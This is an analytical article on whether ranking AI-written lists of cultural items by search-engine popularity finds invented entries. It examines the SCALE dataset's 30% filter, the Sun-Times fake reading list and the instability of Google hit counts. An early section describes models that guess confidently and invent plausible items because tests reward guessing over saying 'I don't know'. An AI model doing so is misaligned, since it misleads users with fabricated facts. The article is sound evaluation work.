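# Using search-engine popularity to find invented items in lists written by AI models

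## What is the long-tail hypothesis, and what problem does it address?

The long-tail hypothesis is that errors in lists written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are concentrated among the entries that a search engine finds least about. A model asked for a hundred Mexican festivals will usually supply a hundred names, but some may be invented and others may be festivals in Guatemala. Someone who can't check the whole list could rank it by search popularity and check only the bottom. How well that works depends on how many of the errors are at the bottom, and how many real but obscure entries are there too.

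A summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* of 18 May 2025 is a small, well-documented example of the problem. The list, part of a 64-page supplement on summer pastimes, recommended 15 books, of which only five exist, according to KPBS's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025), an NPR story. Isabel Allende never wrote *Tidewater Dreams*, the climate novel at the top of the list, and Percival Everett never wrote *The Rainmakers*. Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025) reports that the first real book, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, was eleventh, so all ten invented books came before the five real ones. The syndicator King Features supplied the supplement, which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also distributed. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading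 list*, reported that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and had not double-checked the results.

The fake entries paired real authors with sensible blurbs. Everett could plausibly have written a novel about an American West where artificial rain has become a luxury, and a reader cannot tell from the blurb that he didn't. Anyone with a library catalogue could have checked all 15 titles in half an hour, but the hypothesis matters for lists of hundreds or thousands of entries.

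### Why models invent entries

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this training pushes a model towards falsehoods even if the text contains no errors. Any model can be used to sort true statements from false ones, by counting as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They showed that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in this sorting task, apart from small correction terms. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to sort correct examples from incorrect ones. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that never saw the date in training can only produce something of the right form. In a simplified setting, the share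 of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, at least about 20% of the model's birthday answers should be wrong after this first stage of training. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear many times in the text.

Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it declined to answer more often.

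The problem gets worse as lists get longer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, cites theoretical results on a trade-off between breadth and validity. These results show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A request for three hundred Ghanaian dishes requires much more breadth than a request for the three best-known ones.

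The request also presupposes that three hundred exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured the effect of this kind of presupposition. They questioned 23 models about more than 60,000 plausible names and terms that occur nowhere in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to decline in 9% of cases when asked whether such a named thing exists, and in 31% when asked what the name refers to. Jung and Gonen did not ask for lists, so applying their findings to "give me 30 more festivals" is an inference, though a fairly short one.

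Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots that search the web first are better at declining to answer, probably because the search finds nothing. The long-tail hypothesis relies on nearly the same signal. They expect searching to help less with rare terms and with languages other than English, and both are common in lists of regional dishes and village festivals.

### Why nobody checks everything

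The best-known wording of the hypothesis comes from *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The team wanted a large collection of cultural items, such as dishes, garments, festivals and landmarks, from 29 countries, and used a language model to supply part of it. The model produced up to 300 candidates for each pairing of a country with one of seven subjects.

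That makes 203 lists and as many as 60,900 candidates. Three people from the relevant country judged each item that the project checked, so a complete check would have taken up to 182,700 judgements. At one minute each, which is optimistic for an unfamiliar festival, that is about 3,000 hours of work. Each country would also need its own annotators, since someone from Lima is unlikely to know much about Armenian clothing.

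Checking an item mostly means looking it up or asking somebody who would know. Skimming the lists for odd-looking names would take less effort, but it probably wouldn't work. When Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate names for plausibility, the made-up names of events, works and places scored about as well as rare real ones. The raters did find the made-up names less specific, which might help a careful reader.

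### What the hypothesis states

Stepanyan and colleagues ranked the items in each list by popularity on Google's search engine and sent only the bottom 30% to the annotators, which cuts the number of judgements from 182,700 to about 54,800. They chose the least popular items because they hypothesized that items with lower search traffic are "more likely to be niche, erroneous, or hallucinatory".

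A popularity score is any number from a search engine or similar source used to rank items by how well known they are. A chart of the ranked scores typically has a few famous items with high scores at one end, called the head, and a long stretch of obscure items with low scores at the other, called the tail or "long tail".

The three adjectives in the hypothesis describe quite different things:

- "Niche" covers the locally known item, which is real and belongs in the list, but which few people outside one community know and few websites describe. A soup that the families of a single valley cook at harvest time would be one.
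- "Erroneous" fits the misplaced item, which exists but does not belong in the list. Stepanyan and colleagues gave their annotators the example of the Eiffel Tower as a landmark in Italy.
- "Hallucinatory", in the strict sense, fits the invented item, which names nothing that exists. *Tidewater Dreams* is an invented item.

In real lists, the last two can be hard to tell apart. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, the article that broke the story, described many of the listed books as either non-existent or the work of authors other than those named. One entry partly fits both descriptions. The list credited Brit Bennett with a novel called *Hurricane Season*, about a family waiting for a storm. Bennett wrote no such book, but Book and Film Globe's *These Aren’t the Books You’re Looking For* notes that Fernanda Melchor did write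 a novel with that title. The item is real but misplaced if it consists of the title alone, and invented if it also includes the author and plot. Anyone who counts errors in a list has to choose one of these readings. The second seems better, since the family and the storm were made up.

Both kinds of error also appeared when researchers asked models for long lists of names from books. In *Recall Them All* (2024), 55.3% of the names that a model produced without access to the text did not occur in the book. Other answers were real names that had the wrong relation to the character in question. The lower-ranked answers were mostly wrong, with some right ones scattered among them. The models are old and the ranking did not come from a search engine, so the figures don't carry over to popularity scores. But a popularity filter would also have to handle a tail that is mostly wrong and partly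 right.

A locally known item is still correct, so the hypothesis as published is weaker than it looks. It would hold even if the tail consisted entirely of genuine village soups, because every one of them would be niche. A filter needs the narrower claim that invented and misplaced items make up a larger share of the tail than of the head. Even if that claim holds, a low score doesn't prove that a particular item is wrong and is at most a reason to check it.

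### Four outcomes and two measures

Suppose somebody sets a cut-off and flags every item below it. Each item then ends up in one of four places.

| | Bad item (invented or misplaced) | Good item (exists and belongs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low score: flagged** | Caught | False alarm |
| **High score: not flagged** | Miss | Rightly left alone |

A popularity check will probably flag the soup from the valley by mistake. It will probably also miss Bennett's *Hurricane Season*, at least when someone searches for the title without the author, because the search will find Melchor's book of the same title.

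Two fractions summarise how well the filter did:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad: caught ÷ (caught + false alarms).
- Recall is the share of bad items that the filter flagged: caught ÷ (caught + misses).

Suppose a list of 300 dishes contains 30 bad ones, and we flag the 30% with the lowest scores, or 90 dishes. If 20 of those 90 are bad, precision is 20/90, or 22%, and recall is 20/30, or 67%. Choosing 90 dishes at random, or by a score unrelated to error, would catch nine bad ones on average, for a precision of 10% and a recall of 30%. Checking the flagged dishes therefore finds more than twice as many bad ones as checking the same number at random.

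The size of the cut limits precision and recall even when the ranking is perfect. If a share *f* of the list is flagged and a share *b* is bad, precision cannot exceed *b*/*f* and recall cannot exceed *f*/*b* (nor can either exceed 100%). In the list of dishes, *b* is 10% and *f* is 30%, so even a ranking that put all 30 bad dishes at the bottom would produce two false alarms for every bad dish it caught. In the summer reading list, ten of the 15 titles were bad, but the bottom 30% is only four or five titles, so at least five bad entries would still have been printed.

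### Checking the tail or deleting it

A false alarm does less harm in triage, where a person checks the flagged items and puts the good ones back, than in deletion, where a low score alone removes an item and nobody looks at it again. Stepanyan and colleagues used triage.

A precision of 22% may be acceptable for triage but ruinous for deletion. With triage, the 70 false alarms in the example lead to 70 needless checks, but the list keeps its genuine dishes. With deletion, the same false alarms remove 70 of the 270 genuine dishes, more than a quarter, in order to get rid of 20 bad entries. The dishes lost would be those people have written least about, which are the most valuable entries for a project that sets out to record neglected parts of world culture.

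False alarms can still do harm under triage, because it relies on a checker who can recognise the item. An annotator from the capital may never have heard of the soup from the valley and may mistakenly reject it as invented.

Either way, the ten bad dishes that scored well stay in the list, and they may be harder to spot later because users could reasonably assume the whole list was checked. Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the 70% of machine-written items above their cut-off "may contain unchecked inaccuracies". They report neither precision nor recall for the filter. The annotators' verdicts on the bottom 30% would be enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall also requires a count of the errors in the top 70%, which nobody checked.

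## How have dataset builders used search popularity on lists of cultural items?

The 30% rule was one of the last steps in a longer procedure that Stepanyan and colleagues used to build a dataset called SCALE (Socio-Cultural Artifacts for Language model Evaluation). The dataset combines items from Wikidata, a large open database of facts, with items written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and items contributed by people in nine countries. The researchers ranked only the Gemini items by popularity.

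### Making the lists

The team chose Wikidata because it is the largest open, collaborative database of its kind. Collecting items from it also cost little, so they could cover many countries. Their program started from general entries such as "dish" or "public holiday" and followed links to specific dishes and holidays in each country. But landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of the data, and there were few food and clothing items.

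For each country and subject, the team then gave Gemini the Wikidata items as an exclusion list and asked for 30 others, such as items of clothing from Germany, with names only. They made this request ten times, each time adding the earlier answers to the exclusion list to prevent repeats and push the model towards less common items. This could produce 300 candidates for each country and subject.

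Each of the ten requests presupposed that 30 more items existed, and the wording did not allow for a shorter list. Presuppositions of this kind made models less likely to decline in Jung and Gonen's tests. By the tenth round, Gemini had to avoid as many as 270 earlier answers as well as everything from Wikidata, so that round was probably less accurate than the first. Stepanyan and colleagues do not break their results down by round, although the round number is easy to record and might predict errors as well as search popularity does.

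The exclusion list also affects how well known the top-ranked items are. Wikidata includes the Eiffel Tower, Mont Saint-Michel and Versailles, so a list of French landmarks written by Gemini should contain none of them. The top of that list would be the best-known places that the Wikidata search missed, which may not be very well known. Wikidata may have few entries for Ghanaian clothing, in which case Gemini could still list the most famous garments. The top 70% of a list may therefore be mostly famous items or already fairly obscure, depending on what Wikidata covered, and there is less reason to trust an obscure top 70% without checking.

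### Ranking and checking

The team then ranked the candidates within each list by "web search popularity", using Google's Programmable Search Engine API, which lets programs send queries to Google and read the results. They sent the bottom 30% of each list to annotators.

Because the cut is a fixed proportion, every full list gets 90 checks, whether it contains five bad items or 150. This keeps the budget predictable, and Stepanyan and colleagues say they used the popularity scores to cap the cost of human validation. They give no other reason for choosing 30%.

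Three annotators judged each item in the bottom 30%. All were natives of the country in question, recruited there, and fluent in its main language. They saw the item's name and a category and answered the question "In the culture of your country, is [Item] a part of [Category]?" They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and had to give a brief reason if they were unsure. The guidelines give pizza, as a food in Italy, as an example of a "yes".

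Annotators were asked whether an item belongs, not whether it exists. An annotator who knows that a dish is invented should answer "no", but "no" is also the right answer for a real dish from the country next door or a real hat that Gemini listed as food. An annotator who has never heard of the dish may choose "no" or "unsure". Even a complete table of the verdicts would therefore show only roughly how many items were bad, not how many Gemini had invented.

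I suspect most people would find the question easier for misplaced items than for invented ones. Anyone from Rome knows the Eiffel Tower is not in Italy, but to reject a festival with a plausible name, they have to be confident that no town in the country holds it. The published guidelines do not tell annotators to look anything up.

An item stayed in the dataset if at least one of the three annotators said "yes". The team chose this lenient rule to keep regional items that most people in the country may not know.

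### How much went in unchecked

The design puts a ceiling on each of the numbers involved. The right-hand column covers 29 countries and seven subjects, or 203 lists.

| | One full list | All 203 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Gemini | 300 | 60,900 |
| Items checked | 90 | 18,270 |
| Judgements, at three per item | 270 | 54,810 |
| Items accepted unseen | 210 | 42,630 |

These are upper bounds based on the design, since a list in which Gemini repeated items would be shorter. The proportions should be about the same whatever a list's length.

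The share of unchecked items is higher in the finished dataset than in the candidate lists, because annotators could remove only items that they saw. If they approved all 90 items they saw in a full list, 210 of the 300 remaining items, or 70%, would be unchecked. If they rejected half, it would be 210 of 255, or 82%. Rejecting bad items would still improve the list, even though it raises the unchecked share. In the earlier example of 300 dishes with 30 bad ones, removing the 20 bad dishes in the tail would lower the error rate from 10% to about 3.6%, provided the annotators recognised all 20 and rejected nothing genuine.

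Stepanyan and colleagues admit that the unchecked 70% may contain errors, and promise to explore "more comprehensive validation strategies". They are less careful in their ethics section, where they credit community sourcing and a "crucial human validation step" with ensuring that the data is authentic. For the items that Gemini wrote, this can be true of the bottom 30% at most.

How much the unchecked errors matter depends on how the data is used. The team used SCALE to measure how often items from each country appear in two models' answers when a question doesn't specify a country, for instance when a user wants dishes to recommend to a chef. Averaged over the seven subjects, items from the United States appeared in 63% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and Armenian items in 3%. An invented item would hardly affect these figures, since it is unlikely to appear in an answer. An item listed under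 the wrong country could affect them more. If a famous Guatemalan festival were on the Mexican list, every mention of it would raise Mexico's figure, and the festival would probably rank too high for anyone to check it. Still, only a great many such mistakes could explain the gap between the United States and Armenia.

The team also suggests using SCALE for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up material and gives it to a model before the model answers. Invented items would be a bigger problem there, because a chatbot could recommend one from the dataset to a user.

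### CUBE and the other end of the ranking

Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, had earlier used Google search popularity for nearly the opposite purpose, to find the most popular items on a list. They needed about 1,000 famous dishes, landmarks, and kinds of art or clothing for CUBE, a benchmark that tests whether image generators can draw well-known things from eight countries, including Nigeria, Turkey and Japan.

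The team started with about 500,000 Wikidata entries. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each entry belonged to its country and category, and removed those it rejected. They also used GPT-4 to add popular items that were missing. The resulting list had about 300,000 items, most of them taken from Wikidata rather than generated by a model.

Kannen and colleagues chose the famous items by result count, Google's estimate of how many pages match a query. They set the location of each search to the country in question, so that a Nigerian dish would get the count a user in Nigeria would see. People from each culture then went through the selected items by hand.

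The manual step was necessary because some counts were implausibly high. Japan Monkey Park had 75.9 million results, the Van Museum in Turkey had 35.5 million, and Freedom Park in Nigeria had 17.8 million. Kannen and colleagues attribute these counts to the common words "monkey", "van" and "freedom". They had a similar problem with "Puri", which they describe as the name of both a famous Indian temple and a popular dish.

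CUBE's annotators removed items with inflated counts, as well as items that were in the wrong category, hard to recognise in a picture or not popular enough. Kannen and colleagues do not say how many items they removed for each reason, so we can't tell from CUBE how often result counts are wrong. The three examples show, though, that the errors can be very large.

An inflated count does much less harm in CUBE than it would in SCALE. CUBE's annotators looked at the items that Google ranked highly, and items with low counts stayed out of the benchmark. This excluded some genuine dishes, but the team needed only 1,000 items out of 300,000. In SCALE, the highly ranked items went straight into the dataset. An invented "Freedom Park" would presumably get a high count for the same reason as the real one, and no annotator would see it. Stepanyan and colleagues built on CUBE's method for searching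 Wikidata and share a member, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, with the CUBE team, but they do not mention inflated counts.

Checking what a filter lets through is a common precaution elsewhere. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, started with papers its authors added by hand or found by keyword search. They used a language model to narrow down the search results, then read through all the remaining papers themselves. This kind of check catches papers that the filter wrongly keeps, but not good papers that it discards by mistake.

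### What the SCALE paper leaves out

Four omissions make it hard to judge the popularity filter from the published account:

- Stepanyan and colleagues do not report how many of the checked items the annotators rejected, either overall or for any country or subject.
- They do not report a check of any sample from the top 70%.
- They do not give the query that they sent to Google for each item.
- They do not say which number in Google's response they used as the score.

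The first two would have taken fairly little work to fix. The team must have had the rejection rate, since they needed the verdicts to decide which items to keep. For the second, they could have drawn ten items at random from the top 70% of each list. Those 2,030 items would have needed 6,090 judgements, which would have added about 11% to the annotators' work. The published results are compatible with a rejection rate of 25% in the tail and 5% in this sample, which would support the hypothesis, but also with 15% in both, which would make the ranking useless for finding errors.

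The missing query matters because small changes to it could reorder a list. A search for Freedom Park without quotation marks may match pages that contain the two words far apart. Adding "Nigeria" or putting the name in quotation marks would exclude many of them. Language matters too, since the team prompted Gemini in English, and an English rendering of an Ethiopian dish's name may turn up far fewer pages than the name in Amharic. Kannen and colleagues reported the country setting for their searches, but Stepanyan and colleagues do not say whether they used one.

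The score was probably a count of search results, although the hypothesis refers to "search traffic", which normally means how often people search for something. This is a guess, based on CUBE's use of result counts and on Google's API reference, which describes a field with the estimated total number of results and warns that it "May not be accurate."

These gaps remained after peer review. The preprint by Stepanyan and colleagues and the version published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, describe the filter in almost the same words. The later version adds a paragraph on how the team recruited annotators, but no new figures on what the annotators found. The front page of *SCALE*, Google Research's public repository for the data, lists the seven subjects and mentions the 29 countries but gives no item counts.

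Other researchers could rerun the procedure to fill the gaps, but they have very little time left to do it with the same tool. Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page states that the service is closed to new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027. Existing customers get 100 free searches a day, so searching once for each of 60,900 candidates would take 609 days on the free allowance. Google's announcement of the change, *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, recommends a replacement that covers up to 50 web domains and asks customers who need to search the whole web to contact the company. Fifty domains are unlikely to include a village website that mentions a local soup. A future test will probably have to use a different search service, whose rankings may differ from the ones SCALE relied on.

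### Related work in 2026

No other cultural dataset from 2026 appears to have adopted SCALE's filter. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), a later and more general paper by some of the same researchers, including Stepanyan, warns that hallucinations often compromise cultural knowledge collected from language models. It calls rigorous manual validation by people who know the culture "a critical safeguard". Its discussion of data collection does not mention ranking by popularity. This is weak evidence that the team has abandoned the filter, since a general framework might well omit a cost-saving measure. But the standard it recommends is stricter than the one SCALE met for most of the items Gemini wrote.

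Dev and colleagues also warn against using data from one language model to evaluate another, because the evaluation may inherit the first model's biases and errors. This concern applies to SCALE because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote part of the list that the team used to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o still had a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Pro for 23 of the 29 countries. This is some evidence against a large advantage for Gemini, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias, or one that affects both models.

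Other researchers have used popularity to choose test questions. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a set of tests for the accuracy of long answers, divided Wikidata entries into tiers by popularity and drew a chosen number from each. It included only entries with reasonably complete Wikipedia pages, which are good evidence that the things they describe exist. A low score is therefore much easier to interpret than in SCALE, because it can be read simply as a sign of obscurity.

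*What Makes an Ideal Quote* (2026), the most useful of these studies for judging SCALE, compared human ratings of 200 quotations with a popularity score computed from Bing, Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu. Three annotators rated how widely known each quotation was on a scale from one to five. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the score was about 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. So a search-based score can be a decent but rough measure of fame, at least for quotations and with three search engines instead of one. But the annotators rated only familiarity, so the result doesn't show whether a made-up quotation would score lower than a real one that few people know.

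## What does a search-popularity score measure, and how steady is it?

SCALE probably used a count of search results, which measures how much people have published about an item. Search traffic measures how often people look it up. Researchers have called both of these "popularity", along with at least two other quantities, and the four can rank the same dishes quite differently.

### Four kinds of popularity

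| | What it counts | Who can get it | What happens to rare items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result count** | A search engine's estimate of the web pages that match a query | Anyone with a browser; programs need a search service | Small numbers or zero, with many ties |
| **Search volume** | How often people type a query | Search companies; outsiders see indexes and rounded estimates | Mostly zero or missing |
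| **Encyclopedia page views** | Visits to an item's Wikipedia article | Anyone, free of charge | No score without an article |
| **Corpus count** | Documents or passages that contain the name, in a fixed collection of text | Anyone with the collection, or with a tool that searches it | Exact small numbers, or an exact zero |

Outsiders can see very little of the search volume for obscure items. Google Trends, a free website, shows interest in a term on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the peak for the chosen place and period. It compares up to five terms at a time and shows zero for a term with too few searches. Ranking 300 dishes would take 75 batches, each comparing four dishes with the same fifth term, and most of the dishes at the bottom would probably tie at zero. Keyword tools, which advertisers use to choose search terms, estimate monthly searches, but they round the numbers and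 often have no data for rare phrases.

Wikipedia publishes daily page views for every article in each language. They would work well for ranking famous landmarks but would be almost useless for the items that Gemini wrote for SCALE. The exclusion list covered everything the Wikidata search found, and nearly every Wikipedia article has a Wikidata entry. A candidate would therefore have its own article only if the search had missed it or Gemini had repeated it despite the list, and the rest would have no score.

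Corpus counts have the advantage that anyone who repeats one gets the same number. Jung and Gonen used them to check their made-up names. The ideal corpus would be the model's training text, but Google has not published Gemini's, so a count from an open corpus can only approximate how often an item appears in that text.

Small text collections also miss rare names. Kilgarriff (2007), in *Googleology is Bad Science*, compared Google with a German collection of about 1.4 billion words. On average, a word matched about 83 times as many pages on Google as documents in the collection. At that rate, a name that appears on 80 web pages would appear in about one document, and a name on 20 pages would probably not appear at all. Today's largest open collections are much bigger, but an obscure item, such as a village soup, could still be missing from them.

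Result counts are practical because a search engine gives one for almost any name in any language, and they are cheap. Google charges existing customers of its search API $5 for 1,000 queries, so one search for each of SCALE's 60,900 possible candidates would cost about $300, far less than paying three people to judge each one.

### What Google's API returns

A program that sends a query through the API gets a page of results with titles, addresses and short extracts, along with the time the search took, a corrected spelling if there is one, and an estimated total number of results. Google's reference lists no field for the number of people who made the search. Unless the SCALE team had another, unmentioned source, "search traffic" has to mean the estimated total or something computed from the results.

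The reference lists this total in more than one place, but Google warns about its accuracy only in the part about the query. In the general information about the search, Google describes it simply as the total number of results, so a programmer who read only that description would have no reason to doubt it.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024) reports why Google moved the result count into a menu. Google's Search Liaison, Danny Sullivan, wrote that counts are very broad estimates and "not necessarily a measure of interest or popularity of terms", and recommended that researchers use Google Trends instead. SCALE's team, based mostly at Google, was probably running its queries within about a year of this advice, since its Wikidata snapshot dates from August 2024 and its preprint from October 2025. Trends would not have helped much with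 the tail, though, if it shows zero for most of it.

An invented name should usually have a result count and search volume close to zero, since nobody writes about it or looks it up. The choice of measure matters more for the real items in the list. Thousands of people might look up the date of a town's annual festival even though only a few websites describe it. A minor battle might appear on dozens of history sites that copy the same paragraph, though hardly anyone searches for it. Ranking by result count could therefore send the festival to the annotators but not the battle, while ranking by search volume could do the reverse.

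### Building a score for one dish

Doro wat is an Ethiopian chicken stew. It is a well-known dish, but its result count still depends on a string of choices.

The simplest query is the two words without quotation marks. That query can match a page that mentions a Thai temple, or *wat*, in one paragraph and a hostel owner called Doro in another. Putting the words in quotation marks searches for the exact phrase and excludes most such pages. Quotation marks can change the number of results a lot even for a single word. A reader commenting on *Climategate, Tiger, and Google hit counts* (2009), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reported 30.8 million results for "climategate" without quotation marks and 2.5 million with them.

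Someone might then add "food" or "Ethiopia" to get rid of the remaining temples. The extra word will exclude any recipe that doesn't contain it. It can also raise the count, even though requiring another word should only ever lower it. In the Language Log post's example, Google estimated 13 million results for "Tiger Woods" and 128 million when "car" was added. An added word may therefore reorder a list for reasons unrelated to the dishes.

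The results also depend on the script used for the search. Amharic speakers write the name as ዶሮ ወጥ, and a search for that form will find mostly different pages from a search for "doro wat". Stepanyan and colleagues describe translation as a later step, so they probably searched for names in the Latin alphabet. Amharic also attaches the definite article and many prepositions to the noun, so an exact search for the basic form may miss pages that use another form. The problem is milder in English, but Kilgarriff mentions two researchers who needed 36 queries to cover the forms of "fulfil obligation".

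In the Latin alphabet, the dish is also spelled "doro wot", "doro wet" and "doro wett". Adding up the four counts would count a page twice if it used two spellings. A single query with OR between the spellings should avoid this, but search engines have handled OR badly. Davis (2015), in *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results*, recalls a test from 2005 in which "Chirac OR Sarkozy" returned fewer results than "Chirac" alone. Searching for each spelling separately and keeping the highest count is probably safer.

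Google's API has one setting that favours results from a given country and another that excludes results from everywhere else. The CUBE team set a location for its searches but did not name the setting. Excluding other countries would remove the menus of Ethiopian restaurants in Washington, and perhaps some Ethiopian blogs on foreign servers. Favouring Ethiopia should change only the order of the results, but it may also change the estimate.

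Doro wat has 72 possible scores, because there are two ways to match the words, three options for an added word, two scripts, three country settings and two ways to handle the spellings.

Turning scores into a ranking also requires deciding what to do with ties. Suppose 120 of the 300 dishes on a list have a count of zero, and the budget covers 90 checks. Nothing in the scores distinguishes one set of 90 from another. A sorting program will often leave tied items in the order it received them, so the annotators might see whichever dishes came first in the file. Choosing at random among the tied dishes would at least be fair, and checking all 120 would be better.

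The second choice is whether to rank items within each list or across all lists. Stepanyan and colleagues ranked within lists, so each dish was compared only with other dishes from the same country. This makes some of the choices above less important, because adding a search word that halves every count on a list doesn't change the order. In a single ranking, dishes would be compared with football teams, and most of the checks would probably go to the subjects and countries the web covers least, whether or not those lists had the most errors.

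### How steady are the counts?

On 1 January 2015, the computer scientist Ernest Davis searched Google for the exact phrase "it is you who are mad". Google estimated about 2,840,000 results but returned only 40. When Davis repeated the search on 19 January, the estimate was 119,000 and Google returned 28 results. When he asked Google to include the results it had left out as too similar, the estimate rose to 2,760,000 and the number of results to 50. If the estimate is closer to the truth than the list of results, it is hard to explain why it fell by a factor of 24 in less than three weeks.

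Smaller changes can happen overnight. Kilgarriff ran 30 queries and repeated each one the following day. Nine counts differed by more than 10%, and six differed by a factor of two. The counts vary because the same query can go to different computers, which are at different points in their update cycles and hold different data. Kilgarriff also found that Google's API of the time gave much lower counts than the website, and a substantial number were only one-eighteenth as large. So typing a query into a browser may not be a valid way to check a score from an API.

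van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, followed Google and Bing for almost nine years, from March 2006 to January 2015. They were trying to estimate the size of each engine's index, the collection of pages it can search. They began with 28 words whose frequency they knew from a sample of 531,624 web pages. If a word appears on half of the sample pages and the engine reports a million results for it, the index should contain about two million pages. They averaged the estimates from the 28 words. The results varied dramatically over time, and van den Bosch and colleagues think that changes to the engines' own infrastructure can explain much or all of this. A dish's count could therefore rise or fall sharply while the number of pages about it stayed the same.

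Their review of earlier work also cites Uyar, who found that counts for single words were nearly twice as accurate as counts for queries of several words, which would include the names of most festivals, landmarks and books. It also cites Thelwall and Sud, who found that Bing's estimates could vary by up to 50% and advised against relying on them in research.

Other tests were more favourable. Thelwall (2008), in *Quantitative Comparisons of Search Engine Results*, sent 2,000 words, mostly from English-language blogs, to Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Live Search, and analysed the 1,587 that contained only letters. Google's counts correlated at 0.96 with Live Search's, although they were about five times as large on average. Yahoo's counts correlated at 0.80 with Google's and 0.83 with Live Search's. Thelwall attributes these lower figures to 15 words for which Yahoo corrected an apparent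 mistake and seems to have searched for both forms. The same kind of correction could inflate the count for an invented dish if its name were one letter away from a real one.

In *Objectivity, Reliability, and Validity of Search Engine Count Estimates*, Janetzko also found that counts were reliable when repeated for most of the engines and browsers tested, except for queries with OR or NOT. In *Numeric data in search engine results pages*, Rovira (2008) also used correlations and concluded that the numbers were good enough for comparing websites.

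These results conflict less than they seem to. Thelwall and Rovira mainly asked whether the numbers put things in a similar order, while Davis asked whether one particular number was right. A set of counts can be roughly in the right order and still include a few absurd ones. The queries also differed. Thelwall used single words, while Davis used a six-word phrase, which is closer to the name of a festival or a book.

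Most of this evidence is at least ten years old, and individual faults have appeared and disappeared over time. In 2015, Davis could no longer reproduce several of the illogical results from 2005. A reader who repeated the Language Log searches in 2010 found that adding "car" to "Tiger Woods" now lowered the count, as it should.

The newest measurements of hit counts seem to be from 2018. *Survey and evaluation of web search engine hit counts as research tools* (Sánchez, Martínez-Sanahuja and Batet, 2018) reviews the use of hit counts in computational linguistics. *Hit count estimate variability for website-specific queries in search engines* (Font-Julian, Ontalba-Ruipérez and Orduña-Malea, 2018) tested 100 websites of Spanish rare-disease associations, sampling Google and Bing in two successive years. The estimate varied with the page of results it was read from, and the paper recommends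 the first page because it separates the websites better.

None of this evidence comes from the API that SCALE used in the mid-2020s. Its counts may have been better or worse than those of 2007 or 2015, but there is little reason to think Google put much work into them. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of search quality, told the *Wall Street Journal* in the 2000s that exact counts would take computing power and that most users don't need them. He said only reporters and computational linguists care whether the counts are really precise.

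### Would a ranking survive the errors?

A filter like SCALE's uses only the order of the items, so it still works if every count is five times too high. Kilgarriff searched for German words with several combinations of Google's filters and published the highest and lowest counts for six of the words. The highest count for *Stirn* (forehead), 3.38 million, was more than five times the lowest, 620,000. But the six words come in the same order whether ranked by highest count, lowest count or number of documents in the uncleaned German collection.

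Some evidence supports using web counts to rank rarer things as well. In *Using the Web to Obtain Frequencies for Unseen Bigrams*, Keller and Lapata (2003) obtained web counts for word pairs that did not occur in a given collection of text. These counts correlated reliably with people's judgements of how plausible the pairs were. However, a pair that is absent from one collection can still appear on many web pages, so these pairs may have been much more common than the festivals at the bottom of a list.

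Even moderate errors can change which items near the cut-off get checked. Suppose a list has 300 items, 90 of them flagged for checking, with counts spread evenly from 10 to 10 million on a logarithmic scale. Each factor of ten covers 50 items, and each factor of two about 15. If errors can double or halve a count, items up to about 15 places either side of the cut-off could end up on the wrong side, while the other 75 flagged items would stay flagged. SCALE's lists may have had a narrower range, because the exclusion list removed many famous items. If the counts ran only from 10 to 10,000, about 30 places on each side would be in doubt, or a third of the 90 items that the annotators were supposed to see.

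Correlations for a whole list can hide this. Thelwall's words ranged from everyday words to misspellings and unusual names, and two engines can easily both rank the everyday words as more common. If the logarithms of the counts followed a bell curve, an overall correlation of 0.80 would shrink to about 0.57 among the bottom 30% of words. Thelwall's comparison also left out words with a count of zero, which cause ties.

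Errors in the tail also tend to be overestimates. The count for an item that no web page mentions can't fall below zero, but it can be far too high, and made-up names sometimes return thousands of results. An error as large as the one Davis found would move an item from the bottom of most lists to the top. If that item were invented, the method would miss it, however well it ranked the rest of the list.

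Rare items' scores are also more sensitive to the loss of web pages. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite a study in which as many as 40% of the web addresses on one topic were gone after five years. If 40% of the pages about every dish disappeared at random, a dish with 100 pages would keep about 60 and barely move in the ranking, while a dish with a single page would have a 40% chance of dropping to zero.

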